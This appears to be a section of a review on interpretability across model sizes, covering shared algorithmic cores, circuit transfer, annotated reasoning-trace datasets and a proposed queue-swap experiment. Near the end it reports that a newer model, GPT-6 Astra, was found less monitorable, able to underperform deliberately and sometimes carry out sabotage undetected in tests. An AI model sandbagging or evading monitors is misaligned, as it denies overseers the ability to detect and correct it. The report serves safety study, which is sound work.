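The 70-billion-parameter models are roughly 300,000 times the size of the smallest one, but the tasks in the table hardly get harder as the models get larger. Developers of the leading commercial models in 2026 generally don't publish the models' sizes. Sinha and colleagues included open models with more than 200 billion parameters in their running-total experiments, but tested only the models' replies. Current leading models also write long chains of thought before answering, while nearly all the studies in the table examine how a model answers without written steps.

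### Finding the directions that matter

Training rewards a model for its outputs, so two models can behave identically with very different weights. Schiffman therefore looks for what such models share. The paper defines an algorithmic core as a small set of directions in the activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across separately trained models.

The method first runs the model on many inputs and records the activations at one layer. It then calculates how much a small change along each direction would alter the outputs that matter for the task. A direction belongs in the core if the activations vary along it and the outputs are sensitive to it. If the directions are independent of each other, the score is just the product of the two quantities:

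| Direction | Spread of the activations | Sensitivity of the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Only direction 3 qualifies. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that ranks directions by spread alone, would have picked direction 1. In the general case, Schiffman calculates

H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

Each row of H is the activation vector for one input, minus the average. J contains the sensitivities (the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations). The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which breaks the product into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. Multiplying Hᵀ by the columns of U for the r strongest patterns gives the r directions of the core.

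Two ablations then test the core. Keeping only direction 3 changes the activation (7, 0, 3) to (0, 0, 3), and removing direction 3 changes it to (7, 0, 0). The core is sufficient if the model still does the task with only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance without it. Both ablations test the core as a whole, so they don't show that the model needs every direction in it.

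### Different weights, the same three dimensions

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences generated by a four-symbol Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each symbol is followed by itself 75% of the time and by the next symbol in a fixed cycle 25% of the time. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and always guessing the same symbol gives 25%.

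The models started from different random weights, and their trained weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, the method found a core of three dimensions out of 64. The models were 74.8% accurate both intact and with only the core, and 24% to 26% accurate with the core removed.

The three cores lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. But when Schiffman searched for the best linear translation between each pair, the translated coordinates had correlations of 0.93 to 0.999. Such a search can make even random subspaces look alike. In a larger check with 12 models, the first two correlations between random subspaces were 0.89 and 0.65. The third correlation distinguished the cores more clearly, averaging 0.95 for them and only 0.16 for the random subspaces. So models with the same architecture and training data held the same information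 in different directions.

Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's coordinates at one position from those at the position before. Its eigenvalues, which describe how a linear step stretches and rotates a vector, were almost exactly those of the Markov chain. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Schiffman's view that the models had learned the chain's dynamics, because the symbols in the data already follow the chain. Any coordinates that cleanly record the current symbol would therefore change from one position to the next with the same eigenvalues. Three dimensions are also exactly enough to place four symbols at equal distances. The result shows that the models store the current symbol in equivalent ways, which is close to what the task requires.

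### Cores that grow during training

The next models had two layers and learned to add modulo 53. A compact core formed when they generalised, at around epoch 800. Schiffman fitted a matrix that moves the core's average position for each answer to its average position for the answer one higher. The matrix had no clear structure before the models generalised, but afterwards it was a set of rotations like those Nanda and colleagues had found by hand, although the method was not designed to look for circles. The three models used different frequencies, and more of them than the task requires.

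With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000. When Schiffman turned weight decay off at epoch 900, they stayed compact. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed before the model failed grew, because the model was doing the same calculation on more and more circles.

Weight decay can favour using many frequencies, even though it is supposed to keep a model simple, because it penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose the right answer needs a total lead of 1 over the other answers. A single frequency with strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, while ten frequencies with strength 0.1 incur a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. In the full derivation, frequency k contributes 1 − cos(2πk/p) per unit of strength for modulus p, and the solution with the smallest penalty uses every frequency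 in proportion to its contribution, which means all 26 for modulus 53. The derivation assumes that the frequencies occupy nearly separate directions in the weights. Nanda and colleagues' model also had weight decay but ended up using only five of its 56 frequencies, so the growth probably depends on other details of training too.

The same reasoning predicts how long a model takes to generalise after it has memorized its training examples:

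delay = −Ω × ln(1 − p_crit / p)

Here Ω depends on the training settings, and p_crit is the modulus at or below which the model never generalises. With Ω fitted at about 3,800 and p_crit at about 21, the formula gives a delay of about 4,300 steps for modulus 31 and 890 for modulus 101. The formula fitted the measured delays closely, and models with a modulus of 11, 13 or 17 had not generalised after 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also provides more training examples, so Schiffman enlarged the training set for modulus 31 without changing the modulus. The delay differed from the formula's prediction for modulus 31 by no more than about a third. If it had depended only on the amount of data, it would have been two to four times shorter.

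If the number of important dimensions in a core can triple while the procedure stays the same, a large model in which many components matter isn't necessarily doing anything more complicated than a small one.

### One axis for singular and plural

Schiffman then applied the method to subject–verb agreement in six pretrained models. The prompts had a second noun that differed in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". The score for a plural verb was the sum of the logits for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was".

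In every model, a single direction in the late layers was enough. The table shows the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher plural score than a prompt with a singular subject. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always prefers the wrong form scores 0.

| Model | Parameters | Whole model | Only the axis | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
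| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis made the models worse than guessing, probably because they then matched the verb to the nearer noun, which always had the wrong number. That would also explain why the models did better with only the axis than with all their activations.

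Schiffman compared how strongly individual prompts activated the axis in different models and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Flipping the axis while the models wrote freely made them produce text such as "all men is created equal". It also made them confuse "has" and "have", which had not been used to find the axis.

### Two linked cores for the indirect object

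The indirect-object task takes more than one step because a model has to notice the repeated name before it can choose the other one. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final position alone was sufficient in all six models, and flipping it reversed the answer. But removing it left most of the behaviour intact.

Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name. On new sentences with new names, keeping only the two cores preserved the answer almost perfectly, and flipping either one reversed it. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, at most 4.8% of the size of the activation vector at each position. Removing both lowered scores to between 0.53 and 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5, so in the larger models some of the ability remained outside the cores.

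A matrix connects the two cores by predicting the state at the final position from the state at the repeated name. Schiffman fitted it to ordinary runs, then tested it by replacing the state at the repeated name with the state from a matching sentence that repeats the other name. The matrix predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the final position. A matrix taken from another model, with the coordinates translated, predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for a model's own matrix. When the translation was scrambled, the figure fell to about 0%.

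### Does a shared core mean a shared algorithm?

The agreement axis is good evidence that the models share a representation, but poor evidence that they share a procedure. It appears in the last quarter of every model, and in two of them in the last layer, after the model has computed whether the subject is singular. A model that finds the subject by parsing the sentence and one that takes the first noun could both have this axis, because any model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" has to represent the choice somehow.

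Finding rotations in a modular-addition core also doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place answers on circles, so the matrix for "one higher" would be a rotation in either case. Similarly, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both use curves to compare a position with a target length, but the curves don't show how each model makes the comparison.

The indirect-object result comes closer to showing a shared procedure, because it covers the link between two steps and predicts what a swap will do. It doesn't explain how the model detects the repetition. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to describe a mechanism fully.

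### What counts as the same mechanism

Components are even harder to compare between models than directions. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 4 to do the same job in two models, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that a claim about one model should specify in which respect it is supposed to hold in others, and proposes five:

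| Respect | What two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | components that do the same job |
| Developmental | the point in training at which the components appear |
| Positional | their layer, or their relative depth |
| Relational | the way they interact with other components |
| Configurational | their region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

Induction heads do well by these standards. They appear at similar relative depths in models of many sizes, develop similarly during training, and always work with a previous-token head. Trott suggests that this is because continuing a repeated sequence directly helps predict text, and because researchers can define what the heads do in terms of tokens, without relying on a human concept.

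To test the framework, Trott followed heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the preceding token. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier, and their attention rose more steeply and to a higher peak. The layers in which the heads appeared varied much more.

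The experiment measured where heads attend, which Trott says is not enough to establish what they do. It also covered only a simple behaviour in one family of models. Still, it shows how a claim can hold in one respect and fail in another. Schiffman's Markov models, for example, have the same function but very different configurations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm seemed stable even though the attention heads that carried it out changed.

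### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If the components of a large model correspond to those of a small one, we should be able to predict the large model's circuit from the small model's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues tested this on six tasks in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). They scored the importance of every attention head and MLP in the smaller model, then trained a matrix that converts these scores into scores for the larger model's components.

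To train the matrix, they ran the larger model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one. In a mixed run, components with high predicted scores received mostly their normal activations, and the others mostly their corrupted ones. Training adjusted the matrix so that the mixed run gave the same output as the normal run with as few normal activations as possible. The method therefore requires access to the larger model, but not knowledge of its circuit.

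The results on multiple-choice questions depend heavily on the pair of models. Each score is the circuit's faithfulness averaged over many circuit sizes. An untrained matrix scores about 0.25, so the last column gives the comparison after subtracting that baseline from both scores.

| Smaller and larger model | Circuit found directly | Predicted circuit | Share of direct score | Share above baseline |
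|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.51 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.46 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 1.07 | 0.30 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.37 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.33 | 29% | 6% |

The one clear success involves the smallest step up in size in the Llama-3 family, and it makes the prediction look better than it is because the direct method worked badly on the 3B model. On addition, subtraction and indirect objects, the direct method scored only 0.25 to 0.28, barely better than an untrained matrix. The predicted circuits for addition and subtraction were still a real improvement, scoring about 0.5 even when the matrix had been trained only on other tasks, although for addition those tasks included subtraction.

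The controls suggest that some information came from the smaller model. Shuffling the smaller model's importance scores lowered the result from 0.51 to 0.34 for addition and from 0.48 to 0.27 for multiple-choice questions. Matching components by relative depth, without training a matrix, did no better than the baseline on any task, so a component's position in a small model is a poor guide to its counterpart in a larger one. Even a perfect prediction would show only which components matter, not that both models use them to carry out the same steps.

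Successful circuit analysis of larger models is rare. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues that found mechanisms Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses to answer multiple-choice questions, but they say that most work stops at around 8 billion parameters.

### Different circuits for the same computation

All these comparisons assume that a model has one circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues tested this assumption by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. The models had to copy the word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

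The circuits were sets of connections between components, and they overlapped surprisingly little. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of all the connections that appeared in either, so two circuits of 1,000 connections each would have 556 in common. Circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, and it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that models handle rare words with a separate mechanism.

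But the circuits were largely interchangeable. Adding the connections found in only one band to those found in every condition improved accuracy in other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the original band. In all models but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equally good sets of connections. Small differences in the prompts, or the random choice of words, can change which set it picks.

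They also trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. The same tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these models, so the tests can detect a real difference. However, the main experiments didn't test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components intact, including those the extraction method rejected. In this experiment, doing so raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore seem to work equally well in two models, or on two tasks, partly because the test has restored much of the model.

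### Several mechanisms within one task

Other changes to a prompt do seem to change the mechanism. Across three models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task, including the indirect-object and sequence-completion versions described earlier. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

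The largest group came from entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A general lookup procedure should work regardless of the box's position in the list. For the five pairs of addition problems, by contrast, three circuits worked in both directions and two worked in only one.

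These results don't contradict those of Makou and colleagues, because both groups judge circuits mainly by whether each circuit works on the other's inputs. Changing the words left the mechanism the same, but changing the structure of the prompt often seemed to change part of it. When only one of two circuits fails on the other's inputs, the result is ambiguous, because one version of the task may use everything the other does and something more. The seven cases where both circuits fail are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. They also mean that a small model might match a large one on the version of a task that researchers tested but not on another.

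If the same attention heads serve many tasks, finding them in both a small and a large model isn't strong evidence that the two models share a procedure for any particular task. Makou and colleagues report that in Merullo and colleagues' comparison, mentioned earlier, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium shared about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They also cite Dutta and colleagues, who found that in Llama-2 7B, heads chosen for induction alone preserved more than 90% of accuracy on several different parts of a reasoning task.

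### The case for toy models

One defence of small-model research is that it can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the mechanisms of large models. When researchers choose the task and can trace every step of a small network, they can learn which explanations are correct, how often training leads to the same solution, and what a complete explanation looks like. They can then test which of these findings hold in larger models. Requiring every result to apply to language models from the start would rule out most experiments whose conclusions researchers can check.

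Some mechanisms appear only at scale, which is the usual objection to generalizing from small models. A stronger objection is that studying a small model doesn't show which findings will hold in a large one, so each needs a separate test in a large model, where tests are least conclusive. Researchers also tend to choose large-model tasks that resemble the toy ones, such as short sums, repeated names and verb agreement. Success on those tasks is little evidence about open-ended reasoning. A small model's solution may also depend on the model having only one task, as with Brinkmann and colleagues' model, which stored intermediate results at commas.

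This objection is a strong reason not to treat a small model's procedure as a prediction about a large one, but a weaker reason not to test research methods on small models. In Darade and Thorat's small transformers, a probe could read a quotient that the model didn't pass on, and the same could happen in a larger model. If a method gives the wrong answer on a small model whose mechanism is known, it deserves little trust on a model whose mechanism is unknown. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large model, which may contain backup components and several routes to the same answer that the small one lacks.

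## What annotated reasoning traces can add

To test for an algorithm by swapping an intermediate value, researchers need to know what that value should be at every step. For a sum of two small numbers, they can work it out by hand. Longer procedures need longer records, and several groups have built collections of traces with labels on each step. The labels differ in what they describe. Suppose a model multiplies 7 by 49 and corrects itself on the way:

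| Written step | Execution trace | Correctness | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6 | digit 3, carry 6 | right | calculation |
| 7 × 4 = 28 | product 28 | right | calculation |
| 28 + 6 = 35 | total 34 | wrong | calculation |
| Wait, 28 + 6 is 34 | total 34 | right | correction |
| So the answer is 343 | answer 343 | right | conclusion |

An execution trace records a program carrying out the school method, so it gives the exact value at each step, regardless of what the model writes. A correctness label marks a written step as right or wrong, and a role label describes what the step is for, whether or not it is right. If the model writes 35 when the correct value is 34, only the execution trace supplies the 34, which a researcher could look for inside the model at that moment.

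### Records from running programs

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) presents a generator that produces execution traces as text. The generator covers the 30 textbook algorithms chosen for *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), including insertion sort and breadth-first search. To sort 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 by insertion, it prints the list after each insertion: 2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, then 2 3 4 5 1, then 1 2 3 4 5. Because a program produces every line, nobody has to check whether the steps are right, and the supply of new problems is unlimited.

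These traces are exact but incomplete. To keep them short enough for small models, the generator by default prints only the variable that eventually becomes the answer, though users can change this setting. For a shortest-path algorithm, it prints which node comes before each node on the best route so far, but not the path lengths that the algorithm compares. By the same rule, it would leave out the queue in breadth-first search.

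*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million samples in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct describes in words what a program does as it runs. Some samples include questions about internal states, such as what is on the stack at a given point in a depth-first search. For the algorithmic problems, the researchers compared the intermediate states in the model's descriptions with records of real runs and discarded samples that didn't match. For the maths problems, which make up 45% of the collection, they checked only the final result. They also dropped samples longer than 8,000 tokens, which removed many of the largest problems.

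In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) started from execution logs instead. They ran Python programs in a debugger that records each line and the new values of the variables, then had Qwen3-32B rewrite about 15,000 of these logs as ordinary prose. OpenAI's o3 found no wrong step in 91.5% of 200 sampled texts, compared with 73.0% of texts that Qwen3-32B wrote without a log. The logs make the prose more accurate, but rewording them reintroduces some of the errors that running a program avoids.

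### Judging each step

Much mathematical reasoning doesn't come with a program to run, so someone has to judge the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 solution steps from a version of GPT-4 that people labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers deliberately showed labellers wrong solutions that looked convincing, because these were the most useful for training their checking model, so the dataset is not a representative sample of GPT-4's reasoning. They also used labels only up to the first mistake, so a correction like the one in the table above would fall outside the labelled part.

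Human labels are expensive, and many later projects use automatic ones. When people checked 450 automatic step labels for *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), they changed 46, or about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that people agreed with a model's labels 84% of the time in 50 traces from a system that searches for documents before answering. A stronger model did a second check. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this check, but they matter most for studying how a model reasons.

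Some disagreements come from the rules for labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) checks proofs by translating each step into Lean, a formal language that a computer can verify. In one example, a step correctly stated that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the theorem in a form that the software didn't accept, so the step received the label "theorem misapplication". The project also marks the first unjustified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench, a standard test set, does so only if the gap makes the solution invalid. Two careful labellers, each following one of these rules, could disagree about a clear step.

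In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 programs on 12 inputs each, and labelled the 1,716 predictions that failed. (One of the models is listed as o4-mini in the paper's methods but as GPT-4o in its results.) For each failure, annotators looked for the first statement where the model's account departed from the real run, and for a broader reason for the failure. Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors, such as wrong sums or miscounted lists. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly built the string "aaayyyaba" but gave "aaayyyaab" as its answer. The researchers labelled only failures, so we can't tell from the labels how often a model reached a right answer through wrong steps.

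### Labelling what a step is for

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided traces into pieces of about a sentence. It gave each piece one of eight roles, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and linked it to the earlier pieces that it builds on, checks or contradicts. Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people labelling each trace, and agreed closely. Gemini models then labelled 1,260 more traces from five other models. Compared with the human labels, the best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for roles but only 0.65 for links.

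Using these links, the study found that only 14.4% of wrong steps in reasoning models led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. But if the labelling model misses a link, a mistake that affected the answer will look harmless. A model also judged which steps were wrong, so the exact percentages depend heavily on labels of uncertain quality. The general finding is still plausible, since each trace contained about 19 checks of a recent step.

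Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when models backtrack on what they have written. Their main collection has 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, which attempted 60 problems from the AIME, a US maths competition, 100 times each. Correct traces often included early backtracking, while in wrong traces it continued until the end. In the last twentieth of traces on the 2024 problems, 4% to 5% of segments in correct traces were labelled as moderate backtracking, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Some of this gap may come from hard problems, which cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B also labelled the segments of its own traces.

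In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) annotated 3,376 coding traces using eight kinds of action, including designing a solution, writing code and checking it. Models that had to predict a program's output mostly tracked its state, while models that had to fix a bug repeatedly found evidence, made a change and checked it. Traces that the researchers classed as invalid more often contained repeated redesign and reflection without progress. This is partly due to how they defined validity, because a trace counted as valid only if it progressed coherently towards a solution. Yin and colleagues state that their patterns are regularities in the text, not direct evidence of what happens inside the model.

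The main collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Size | Source of the traces | Labeller | Check on the labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRS-Text | unlimited | programs | the programs themselves | exact by construction | 30 textbook algorithms |
| TracePile | 2.6 million samples | Qwen2.5-72B describing program runs | the same model | comparison with real runs; final result only for maths | algorithms, coding contests, maths |
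| Jung and colleagues | about 15,000 traces | debugger logs reworded by Qwen3-32B | debugger | o3 found no wrong step in 91.5% of 200 | programs for science, maths and logic |
| PRM800K | 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions | a version of GPT-4 | people | no agreement figure given with the method | competition maths |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | 1,716 failed predictions | four reasoning models | people | discussion until consensus | predicting a program's output |
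| ReasoningFlow, by hand | 31 traces | QwQ-32B-Preview | people | agreement of 0.89 for roles, 0.92 for links | maths, physics, chemistry |
| ReasoningFlow, automatic | 1,260 traces | five models | Gemini models | 0.87 for roles and 0.65 for links against human labels | maths, science, arguments |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 6,000 traces | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | no agreement figure given with the method | 60 competition problems |
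| Yin and colleagues | 3,376 traces | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | agreement of 0.82 with people on a sample | four coding tasks |

The agreement figures use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the collections. Collections with more realistic reasoning also tend to have less exact labels. The most reliable labels are in collections that describe programs, while labels for a model's own free reasoning depend most on judgement.

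### Better scores after training on traces

Most of these collections exist to improve models, and they often do. Lightman and colleagues trained one checking model on step labels and another on final answers alone. For each of 234 questions from recent exams, both models picked the best of 100 solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the other 63.8%. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, so the step labels improved the choice between finished solutions without changing how the model produced them.

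Training the solver itself gives more mixed results. Jung and colleagues compared several kinds of training data for Qwen3-4B, using its average score on seven tests:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 56.7 |
| program code | 47.2 |
| raw debugger logs | 36.4 |
| model-written reasoning, without logs | 56.9 |
| debugger logs reworded as prose | 58.5 |

The raw logs and the prose describe the same program runs, and the logs are more exact. Yet training on the logs cut the model's score on one set of maths problems from 59.5 to 3.1. The model probably learned to write in a format that doesn't suit the tests, since training on correct calculations is very unlikely to have removed its knowledge of arithmetic. If the wording of a trace can change scores this much, a rise in scores is weak evidence that a model has learned the procedure the trace records.

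Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine maths tests rose from 57.4 to 64.8 after training on TracePile. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by only about one point, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 50.9 to 44.8. A larger Qwen model wrote the descriptions, so part of Llama's gain could come from imitating how a stronger model works. In a further experiment, scores on CLRS problems rose for all four models, but some of TracePile's training data came from the CLRS-Text generator.

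Training on exact traces doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general procedure either. CLRS-Text trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma on all 30 algorithms at once, and the model could barely solve problems larger than those it was trained on. Earlier graph neural networks, a different kind of model trained on the same algorithms, handled problems four times as large. One possible reason, which Shaw and colleagues had already shown with their parity programs, is that traces of short examples may never use some of the rules that longer inputs need.

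A multiplication study from January 2026 shows how hard such gains are to interpret. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They trained it first on four subtasks (extracting a digit, multiplying two digits, adding the carry, and attaching a digit to the result), then on 1,800 solutions with every step written out. It solved 42.1% of new problems, compared with 13.5% for a model that had skipped the subtasks. They conclude that their approach lets models "acquire a resolution logic".

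Their own figures suggest that the model learned the algorithm only partially. Before the last round of training, it got at least 99% of each subtask right. A five-digit number needs each subtask about five times, so with independent errors the model should have solved roughly 90% of the problems, but it solved fewer than half. It had apparently learned the subtasks much better than it had learned to combine them into an algorithm, which requires keeping track of the carry and moving to the next digit. The test problems were also no longer than the training ones, so even a much higher score wouldn't have shown that the method works for numbers of any length.

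Ben Slama and Armetta also did not look inside the model. It may have improved because it follows the written method more reliably, because it learned to lay out its answers better, or because it had extra practice with digits. Changing a carry, in the text or inside the model, could help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

All labels on a model's own text raise the question of trace faithfulness, or how closely the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of column addition didn't match the calculation that researchers traced inside the model. But blocking Olmo-3-7B's attention to the carries it had written disturbed its later steps, so written steps are sometimes part of the computation.

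Lee and colleagues compared the two more broadly using Thought Anchors, a method that hides one step of a trace from the model's attention and measures how much the probabilities of a later step change. If the text faithfully reflects the computation, hiding a step should mostly affect the steps that build on it. For QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems, these measurements predicted the links between steps in the text better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming each step depends on the ones just before it.

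This mismatch could mean that the model computes its steps differently from how it writes them down. It could also reflect errors in the links, which models labelled with the modest accuracy described above. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distance between steps adds noise to such measurements, and hiding a step may have little effect if the model has restated its result elsewhere. The mismatch is therefore a good reason not to treat a labelled trace as a diagram of the computation, but it is weaker evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

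For the newest models, the evidence is mostly about monitorability, which is how well a person or another model can detect things such as attempted sabotage by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed when asked to carry out sabotage. The model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

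OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Monitorability also differs from the faithfulness of a calculation, because a model could leave out its motives and still write down the carries it uses. But the result shows that what a chain of thought reveals can change between models, so a finding about the traces of QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for a later system.

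Architecture could widen the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which reuse their layers and so can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expect other companies to extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps are completely opaque to people. If that happened, labels on written steps would cover less of the reasoning, and researchers would depend more on examining the model's internal computation.

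### Swapping the queue in breadth-first search

Execution traces could help with that because they supply the values to look for. An experiment might use breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of nodes to visit. The search repeatedly takes the node at the front of the queue. If it has already visited that node, it moves on. Otherwise, it writes the node down and adds the node's neighbours to the back of the queue.

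The prompt lists the links of a graph, and the model has to write the nodes in the order of the search. It never writes the queue. In both prompts below, A leads to B, C, D and E, which lead to F, G, H and I respectively. They differ only in the order in which they list A's neighbours:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's neighbours as listed | B, C, D, E | C, B, E, D |
| Written so far | A B C D E F | A C B E D G |
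| Queue | G, H, I | F, I, H |
| Correct next node | G | F |

The researchers would first run the algorithm on thousands of such graphs and record the queue after each node. These records label every point in the model's output. They would then train probes to read each of the first three places in the queue from the model's activations. They would also train the same probes on an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the queue a probe can recover without anything the model learned in training.

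Then comes the swap. Using an interchange intervention, they replace the queue in the original run with the one from the second, and leave everything else alone. The model now has the queue F, I, H, but F is already in its text. The algorithm skips F, so the model should write I. Other answers would point to other explanations:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| I | the model used the new queue and skipped F |
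| G | the swap missed the queue, or the model worked it out again from the text |
| F | the swap carried over the second prompt's answer, or the model doesn't check for repeats |
| H | the swap removed G without supplying a new queue |

The model can't easily produce I by copying from the visible text, because the original text still points to G and I is not the correct next node in either prompt. In a real experiment, the names would be random, so that the model couldn't rely on alphabetical order, and the links would be shuffled, so that no part of the prompt listed the queue. As a further control, the researchers would swap the same number of randomly chosen directions, which should rarely lead to I.

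To guard against another false carry like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers should also fit the probes and the swap on trees of one shape, then test them, without refitting, on deeper trees, on nodes with several children, and on graphs where two routes lead to the same node. Deleting the queue's directions should damage the search much more than it damages an unrelated task, such as copying a list of names.

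Finally, they would repeat the experiment on a model from another family. They would have to find new directions, because two models may store a queue in different places, but they would keep the same predictions and required success rate. If both models passed the test on unfamiliar graphs, that would be good evidence that both use something equivalent to a queue.

This pair of prompts can show at most that the model stores a queue or something equivalent. The model might instead store the order of B, C, D and E and look up where each one leads. Swapping in the order C, B, E, D would also produce I, because E follows B and leads to I. Another pair of prompts could distinguish these possibilities. If D led to I and E led to H in the original prompt only, swapping in a stored queue would still produce I, while swapping in a stored order would produce H.

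### What a larger corpus could change

A larger collection of this kind would help with two shortages, in the variety of tasks and in matched examples. Programs could generate traces for the simple tasks that the AlgEval programme calls for, such as sorting, searching and graph problems. The study of word patterns in Llama3-70B patched only 20 prompts, and Dalton swapped carries in only 64 pairs. From millions of execution traces, researchers could pick out pairs that differ in only one variable, including rare cases such as a carry that travels through every column.

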